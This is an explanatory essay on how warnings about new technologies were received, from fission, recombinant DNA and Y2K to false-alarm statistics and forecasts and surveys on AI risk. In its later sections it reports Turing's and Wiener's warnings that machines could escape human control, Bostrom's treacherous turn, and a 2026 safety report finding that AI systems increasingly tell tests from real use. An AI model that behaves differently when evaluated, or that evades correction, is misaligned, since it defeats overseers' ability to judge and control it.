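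Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. His team fired charged particles at atoms, and most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to assume the same of methods that nobody had thought of. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret, which made his warning a private one. His argument was also incomplete, because he did not know which element would work, or whether any would.

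Physicists took five years to find the missing piece. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had probably split uranium in 1934 without realising it. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two. By March 1939 Szilard had helped show that the splitting nucleus released extra neutrons.

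Szilard asked other physicists to keep such results quiet, but a French group published theirs in April. He then persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. The American government responded by building its own bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years after Hahn's experiment. The warning therefore helped create the weapon Szilard feared, although he feared it most in German hands.

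People who distrust confident experts like to tell this story. A fair collection of such cases would also include proposals that experts were right to dismiss, such as the 1989 claim of nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and there must be far more of those.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people. Nobody had evidence either way. Berg put off the experiment. In 1973 other researchers found an easy way to move genes between species, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause the experiments that most worried the group.

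About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now thought the dangers were too speculative to justify rules. The American government turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

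This quiet period has lasted half a century without an accident ending it, and evidence has removed most of the worry. In one set of tests, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The government began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special precautions.

Relaxing the strict rules on gene-splicing tested whether they had been necessary. If they had been preventing disasters, accidents should have increased as laboratories dropped them and ran more experiments. No epidemic followed, so the fear was probably a false alarm for ordinary gene-splicing. There is much less evidence about work on dangerous germs, which stayed under strict containment. The precautions led to a pause of about seven months and several years of restricted research, particularly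 on tumour viruses.

### The Year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1931 by subtracting 31 from 99 to get 68, but in 2000 it would subtract 31 from 00 and get −31. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in print in 1971. Hardly anyone disputed the arithmetic. Programmers answered that memory was expensive and that companies would replace their programs long before 2000. Many of those programs were still running in the 1990s.

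The 29 quiet years were not evidence of safety, because most of the programs had not yet processed the dates they would mishandle. But in the late 1990s, some shop tills failed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Companies and governments then searched their systems, and the usual estimates of their worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Some repairs added the missing digits, while others made programs treat low numbers, such as 00 to 29, as years from 2000 onward.

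Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The most serious known harm was at a hospital in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them got the wrong result from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome.

Sceptics of the Y2K repairs point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less on them and had no more trouble. Defenders answer that these countries relied less on computers, used software that foreign suppliers had already corrected, and started after others had found out which systems mattered. Both sides are probably right about different parts of the spending. A bank that had done nothing would have miscalculated interest and payments, but the predictions of falling aircraft and national blackouts rested on much less evidence. Settling how much of the spending was wasted would require comparing similar organisations that did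 and did not repair similar systems.

| Case | First warning | Usual reply | Quiet period | What ended it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, lung cases and jagged dust | There is less dust than before | 32 years to an official study, 62 to the mesothelioma link | Surveys of workers and patients | Weak rules in 1931, a ban in 1998–99 |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s, a known poison and workers' deaths | Too dilute to hurt the public | About 40 years | Measurements of lead in ordinary people | American phase-out from the 1970s to 1996 |
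| CFCs | 1974, chemical theory | Nobody has measured a loss | 11 years | The Antarctic ozone hole | Spray-can ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 |
| Fission | 1933, an idea without a suitable element | "Moonshine" | 5 years to fission, under 12 to Hiroshima | An experiment in Berlin | Secrecy, then a weapons programme |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971, a possible danger without data | Too speculative | More than 50 years, still unbroken | Tests and experience ended most of the worry | A pause and strict rules, relaxed from 1979 |
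| Year 2000 bug | 1971, arithmetic | The programs will be gone by then | 29 years | The calendar | Repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars |

### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, is the best-known collection of such histories. In each of its case studies, people ignored a warning and harm followed. Its editors also asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

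In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for claims that governments had overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. They took this evidence from international expert panels where possible, then from national agencies, then from their own reading of the research.

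Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the Agency's second volume, list all 88 with a verdict on each. Adding up the verdicts gives this result:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
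| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Three of the four false alarms led to warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of American corn in 1971 for fear that a blight would return. The fourth, swine flu, was the most harmful. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught a new flu virus in January 1976, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, and scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of 107 reported cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. No epidemic occurred.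 Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible on the evidence of the time, which seems right.

The 88 cases are all alarms that somebody had already called false, so four out of 88, or 5%, measures how often that accusation holds up by a strict standard, not how often alarms are false. The definition also excludes false alarms that regulators did not act on, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led parents to refuse a useful vaccine. If every suspected hazard in the unsettled and unregulated groups eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 47, or 53%. The evidence on some of the unsettled cases has moved in that direction. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

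Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks as real. He said they had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. With criteria like these, he wrote, even a risk that does not exist could count as real. Some of their classifications support him. For example, they classed the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American food regulators consider it generally safe.

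Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. Their method cannot support this comparison because they did not count the ignored warnings in the same way. Their claim that the critics' lists are unreliable is better supported. Nearly a third of the 88 cases appear in one publication by an advocacy group, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

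A better way to estimate the false-alarm rate is to start from a list that someone drew up before the outcomes were clear. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur did this. He took 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in a 1977 book, and judged them a generation later. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were false. With only 31 cases, the underlying false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-fifths. The list also contains only warnings that became public controversies, so the rate among more obscure warnings is unknown.

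Mazur found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agency or a campaign group. Warnings that appeared alone were also true more often than those that arrived amid other health scares. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be true. The warning about CFCs fits this pattern well. But the pattern would have given people reason to doubt Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides in *Silent Spring*, because she was writing as a journalist and readers already had other health scares in mind.

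### Wildavsky's verdict on the same evidence

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that most such warnings were wrong. For *But is it true?* (1995), he and a group of students, none of them scientists, read the research behind dozens of environmental scares. According to The New Republic's *Balance in the Earth*, they found none nearly as serious as environmentalists had claimed. They concluded that the ban on the pesticide DDT had done more harm than good, and that asbestos in schools posed no detectable danger to children. CFCs were a partial exception. Wildavsky accepted that unlimited growth in their use would be unwise but doubted the loss of ozone would do much damage.

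Some of Wildavsky's judgments have aged badly. He found no credible evidence to support fears of global warming, for example. In other cases he and Hansen and Tickner hardly disagree about the facts, but he was asking whether the harm was as large as people had said, while they were asking whether there was any. Wildavsky wrote that acid rain was no significant danger in America except in a few places, such as some high-altitude forests. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk, citing a government assessment that found damage to some sensitive forests, especially high ones in the east.

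Both sides chose cases that suited their question. The Agency's first volume includes only warnings that came true, so all its cases seem to support more caution. The New Republic's reviewer, the historian Alan Brinkley, complained that Wildavsky had also been selective, leaving out air and water pollution, where the dangers were undeniable and regulation had achieved a great deal. Either book alone would mislead a reader about how often warnings prove correct.

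In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky distinguish anticipation (preventing harm in advance) from resilience (learning from harm and recovering). They argue that people seldom know enough for anticipation, which requires knowing what will happen, when, and how to stop it without making things worse. Because resilience requires general resources such as wealth and knowledge, they conclude that growth makes people safer even against dangers nobody has foreseen.

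Waiting for harm before acting works well when the harm appears quickly, starts small and is reversible. A shop that waited for its till to fail in January 2000 could have it repaired within days. Waiting works badly for asbestos because mesothelioma can take 40 years to appear after exposure. A country that stops all exposure on the day it notices its first case will still see new cases for four decades.

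### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

The false-alarm rate alone doesn't determine whether to act on a warning, because acting on a false warning and ignoring a true one rarely do equal harm. Suppose a warning has a 5% chance of being right, and people will lose 100 if it is. A precaution that costs 2 and halves the chance of the loss would be worth taking, because it reduces the expected loss by 2.5.

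- Without the precaution, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5.
- With it, the expected loss is 2 + 0.025 × 100 = 4.5.

The precaution is worth taking even though the warning is 95% likely to be false. It would stop being worthwhile if the warning had less than a 4% chance of being right, because the expected saving would then be below 2.

The right decision will usually look wrong afterwards, as with salting roads before a possible frost. Precautions against 20 such warnings cost 40 in total, and on average only one of the 20 warnings is true. The precaution works half the time, so about one in 40 prevents a disaster, and even that one looks like a false alarm because nothing happens. A fair critic would have to judge all 20 together. Acting on them costs 90 on average, including the damage precautions fail to prevent, while doing nothing costs 100.

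The margin is small, and it is easy to leave something out. The cost of 2 must include any harm the precaution does, as the swine flu vaccine did, and any loss of trust after false alarms. If the precaution prevents only a third of the losses, it saves less than it costs. The 5% figure also needs a basis, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss.

Precautions less burdensome than a ban are easier to justify. In the 1970s, scientists found that the nitrites in cured meat can form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. American regulators therefore still allowed nitrites, but required producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Average nitrite levels in cured meat later fell to a fifth of their earlier level.

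People could also pay for research first. If a study costing 0.5 reveals for certain whether the warning is true, they need the precaution only 5% of the time, and the expected total is 0.5 + 0.05 × (2 + 50) = 3.1, which is better than acting at once. But if the answer comes so late that the precaution prevents only a tenth of the loss, the total is 0.5 + 0.05 × (2 + 90) = 5.1, which is worse than ignoring the warning.

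### Collingridge's dilemma

The British philosopher David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but usually don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, workers have jobs in them and customers depend on the product, so change is slow and expensive. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling re-examined his work for current debates about responsible innovation.

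The Year 2000 bug shows how much the cost of controlling a technology can rise. In 1971, storing two more digits for the year would have taken a little more memory in each record. By 1999, the repairs cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Leaded petrol also became harder to control. Its makers had already stopped selling it in 1925, but 50 years later almost every car and filling station depended on it.

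But control does not always get harder at the same rate. CFCs had been in use for more than 40 years when Molina and Rowland published their theory, and governments agreed on cuts 13 years later. A few large companies made most of the world's supply, and they could expect to sell the substitutes. Fission was hard to control from the start, because several laboratories could do the experiments and a war was coming. Some people also foresaw the effects of asbestos, lead and the date bug early on, which the dilemma assumes nobody can do, but others could not tell their warnings from the many that would come to nothing.

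Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be mistaken, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. The scientists at Asilomar came close to this by starting with strict rules and relaxing them as they learned more. In 1976 a member of the committee advising on the swine flu vaccine similarly proposed manufacturing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to some accounts, the official in charge and a few others discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because they thought that if the epidemic came, people would fall ill and die before the vaccine could reach them.

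## Texts, surveys and forecasts on how AI warnings were received

Leo Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. Mathematicians began to warn about intelligent machines decades before such machines existed. For a long time, others could judge these warnings only by their logic and by guesses about when the technology would arrive.

### From Turing to Good

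Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, warned about thinking machines in two radio talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he compared this danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us. He said people don't worry about pigs because we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer, but he thought the danger from machines was much closer. *Mocking AI Panic*, a 2015 article, quotes his view that the danger was "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

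The long harmlessness of pigs is good evidence that they will stay harmless, because they have had thousands of years to become dangerous and their intelligence changes very slowly. Electronic computers, however, had existed for only a few years, and engineers were constantly improving them. Few of Turing's colleagues took the subject seriously. *Can Digital Computers Think?* begins with his guess that most scientists regarded talk of "mechanical brains" as a newspaper stunt.

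Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore always step in. His main example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

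Wiener accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, but warned that they may understand it too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. People also have to know that a machine needs stopping. Wiener imagined a factory instructed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have halted production six months earlier. He concluded that if a machine acts too fast for people to correct it, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. They also could not always rely on learning from experience. A machine that ran a nuclear war could not learn from real ones, because enough wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity.

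Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* four months later. He argued, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine has no will of its own and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, in his view, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel knew that his program could find moves he had not thought of, but he had chosen its goal and the procedure by which it improved. On this view, people who fear a machine should look at whoever wrote its instructions.

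Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than it seemed, since the bottle factory in Wiener's example also does exactly what its owner told it to do. They disagreed about whether people would notice a bad instruction in time. Samuel was right about the programs of 1960, because anyone could stop a game of checkers. His argument fits modern language models less well, because they learn much of their behaviour from huge amounts of text and nobody specifies that behaviour in advance.

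Twenty years later, Samuel thought events had proved him right. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) described an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and found it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". But few computers in those 20 years learned anything, and very few made important decisions without people. The calm was therefore weak evidence about the machines Wiener had in mind, though it was good evidence about computers as businesses used them. Samuel also wrote that computers had improved far more than Wiener expected in the early 1950s, and that Wiener would have been even more afraid if he had foreseen this improvement.

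These warnings reached the public. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener told an interviewer that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand, mainly because of intellectual laziness. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told Fortune readers that the idea of devices destroying their makers had always haunted humanity. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes a decade of such worries. They had some basis, since the number of general-purpose digital computers used by American manufacturers doubled about once a year, from seven in 1951 to 7,500 ten years later. But much of the debate was about jobs, dehumanising work and nuclear weapons rather than machines that might outthink people.

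I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This warning took up half a sentence in a paper that argued for building the machine soon, because Good thought human survival depended on it.

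I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In 2009, the main American association of AI researchers held a panel on the field's long-term future. Its conclusion, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control.

### Promises that failed

The researchers of 2009 had reason to be sceptical, because their field had a history of bad forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985. Two years later the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

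The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such claims in a 1965 report. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply to him, has a chapter headed "Liars?" about whether Simon hid unexpected difficulties. One of its sections is called "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". In 1973 a critical review by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut most of its support for AI research.

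Anyone who heard a forecast of "twenty years" in 1965 had good reason to doubt it in 1985. But some forecasts were accurate. Wiener reported in 1960 that friends of his expected a computer to play chess at master level in 10 to 25 years, and a program called Belle earned the title of master in 1983.

The failed forecasts are also better evidence about the timing of AI than about its dangers. Wiener and Turing warned that if machines become cleverer than people, people may lose control of them. Wiener gave no date and Turing allowed a thousand years, so a late arrival does not refute their claim. But no length of calm could refute it either, which is a weakness, and a sceptic may fairly ask what evidence would.

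### Overpopulation on Mars

By 2015 AI systems could recognise faces and transcribe speech, and Stephen Hawking and others were warning about superintelligence. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought it might become a serious problem in a few centuries, but that working on it so soon would not be productive.

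Ng thought dangerous AI was distant and doubted that working on safeguards early would be useful. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who made the second point more exactly by comparing the design of safeguards for such an AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ng wanted people to work instead on problems they could already define.

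In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that safety methods might take even longer to develop than superintelligence, so there may be no time to spare even if the danger is distant. Their survey is partisan, since they sort sceptical arguments by the type of mistake they assume each one makes, but this point is sound.

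Littman's objection has been partly tested, because some people did start early. Their work was useful mainly when it could be tried on the AI systems that existed at the time. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better, and companies later used the same approach to make chatbots follow instructions. Years of mathematical work on ideal reasoning agents, however, have had little visible effect on how companies build AI.

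In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure how worried experts were. He asked 193 fellows of the American AI association when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, which he defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 said never. Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

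*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, responded that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects it in 30 years can still be very worried, and Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close. The paper cited a different survey, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That survey also had a weakness, because some respondents were recruited at conferences on general AI, where people are more likely to take the idea seriously. Etzioni's question about timing was reasonable, and the experts who ruled out superintelligence within ten years were right by Bostrom's demanding definition.

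### No fire alarm

Experts who thought the danger from AI was decades away could plan to start worrying when it came closer. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this plan would fail because they would never get a signal to start.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students who sat with calm strangers mostly failed to report smoke. He thought they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that general AI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would have no such alarm. People would dispute every sign of it until the AI itself was running.

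Yudkowsky gave several reasons for this prediction. Even the people closest to an invention often think it is far off. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. In early 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and he achieved one in December 1942. People outside the leading group know even less. AI researchers also judge the distance by how hard their current work feels, but frontier work always feels hard, and later tools make this year's difficult tasks easy.

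Each AI success is also ambiguous. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. The same doubt applied when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. Most of them agreed that general AI was very far off. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no system would score 80–90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The prediction held for its two years, but a system had reached 90% by the end of 2019, which shows that experts can be right about the next two years and still know very little about the year after.

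The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived soon after somebody doubted them. He conceded that people had also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away. Fermi's estimate also did not stop anyone from acting. When he called a chain reaction a remote possibility and explained that he meant 10%, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if you may die of it. Szilard and Fermi were soon experimenting together.

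Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, criticised the fire alarm comparison in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that alarms work mainly by removing embarrassment, since they also provide evidence, wake people up and trigger a drill that everyone has practised. More importantly, people deal with many dangers that have no alarm. They argue, gather evidence, follow someone they trust or act alone, and opinion shifts over years. Governments agreed to the ozone treaty, for example, while scientists were still working out what caused the Antarctic hole. Grace suggested that if embarrassment is part of the problem, people can work on reducing it instead of waiting for an alarm.

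Etzioni, unlike Yudkowsky, expected warning signs before general AI arrived. In 2020 he proposed several "canaries", including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of Turing's test of conversation. When one of these milestones was reached, he said, people would have ample time to prepare. Computers had already mastered one of his limited tests, Winograd schemas, by then. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and in a 2025 experiment judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. None of these events set off an organised response, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But the canaries may also have been poorly chosen, since driverless taxis are weak evidence of how close general AI is.

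### After the statements of 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open letter called for laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months. It eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

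Yudkowsky doubted that such concern would become respectable until very near the end, but within six years prime ministers were voicing it. He may have been wrong, or the end may be near, and nobody can yet be certain which. Grace's account fits the year better, because opinion shifted in response to a product, a letter, a resignation and a summit rather than a single alarm.

Yudkowsky's predictions about agreement and action held up better. No leading laboratory paused for the proposed six months, and prominent researchers, including Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the extinction warning. Yampolskiy had written in 2021 that people in an industry cannot be counted on to support limits on it. The executives' signatures seemed to contradict him, but the sentence they signed committed them to nothing, and some critics saw it as advertising.

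Surveys suggest that what AI researchers said in public changed more than what they believed in private. AI Impacts surveyed 738 of them in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 48% gave at least a 10% chance. In a much larger survey in late 2023, the median was still 5%. Many researchers had therefore been worried while the field looked calm, much as the students in the smoke may have been. The comparison is imperfect because only about one in six of the people contacted took part each time, and worried people may have been more likely to respond.

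### How far away it has seemed

AI Impacts has also asked researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table compares their answers with two other sets of forecasts.

| Forecast | Date by which the chance reaches 50% | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
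| Metaculus, end of 2024 | about 2031 | about 6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |

The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came 13 years closer in a little over a year, during which ChatGPT and its rivals appeared. This shift is the clearest sign in these data of a distant event suddenly seeming near, although the new date was still 24 years away.

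The answers also depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts asked a random part of its 2016 sample when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two questions should have similar answers, but this one gave a date about 120 years away. In 2023 the two answers were still 69 years apart. One explanation is that people who got the occupation version had first considered several jobs individually and had already committed to late dates for the harder ones. Because the phrasing can shift these forecasts by decades, they are a weak reason either to relax or to panic.

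The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are generalists with good records on other questions. The experts thus gave roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it will happen by 2050.

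On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, about 1,900 people had answered a similar question by July 2026, and their median forecast was October 2032. The difference comes partly from definitions. The Institute's experts had to imagine an AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job. The Metaculus question has lower standards for knowledge and programming, but it also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, doesn't require a robot and had a median of August 2028. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may also expect more from the technology than others do.

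During 2025 and 2026, the Metaculus median date for general AI moved later by about as much time as had passed, so it stayed around six years away. Good forecasting can produce this pattern, though sceptics may take it as a sign that the date will keep receding. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if general AI had a constant chance of about 11% of arriving each year, the correct median forecast would remain six years until the day it arrived.

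Unlike someone waiting for a particular roll of a die, AI researchers can see their systems improving. The predicted wait for general AI stayed the same, which means that forecasters watched those improvements and thought, on balance, that they had brought it no closer.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on jobs

Forecasts about particular tests can now be checked against results. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top professional, but one did so two years later. In 2022 superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Institute concluded in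 2026 that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

Predictions about practical work have often erred in the other direction, by expecting too much of AI. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists. Carmakers promised fully self-driving cars by about 2020. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. Machine learning specialists had predicted that the tools would cut the time by 38%, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. Newer tools are much better, so the experiment is evidence about the forecasters' accuracy rather than about current AI.

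Experts who underestimated mathematical AI may therefore also be too pessimistic about general AI, but they could instead be repeating the radiology mistake of assuming that a system with a high score can do the whole job. Which error is more relevant depends on the type of harm, since attackers can use systems that are too unreliable for hospitals.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break the guests' reasoning into premises, and two people checked the results for 30 speakers. The study found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Opponents mostly agreed about current facts and differed over forecasts and what causes what. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable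 but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but if the finding holds more widely, better facts about present systems won't resolve the disagreement.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts with the backing of 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they adopt before the evidence is firm may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may act too late, especially if AI improves in sudden leaps.

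The 2026 edition kept the term and also reported that AI systems were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which made good test results weaker evidence of safety. This problem is similar to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but milder.

Slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse. The European Union's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. If the tasks that AI can complete doubled in length every four months, as recent estimates suggest, they would grow about a thousandfold in that time, for example from one minute to 17 hours.

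In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence can itself delay regulation. They accept that evidence is irreplaceable. But AI companies hold much of the relevant data and choose what to publish, and researchers find it easier to document familiar harms than new ones. A high standard of proof therefore excludes some risks, however serious they are. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research partly to put off regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for proof, though it doesn't show that a particular request is insincere.

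They propose that the first rules should produce evidence. Governments could require companies to register powerful systems, report incidents, let outsiders inspect their work and protect employees who raise concerns. California has moved in this direction. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive AI systems, partly because he thought it wasn't based on evidence about where the risks lay. A year later he signed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The demand for evidence delayed legislation by a year, but it also led to a law that collects some.

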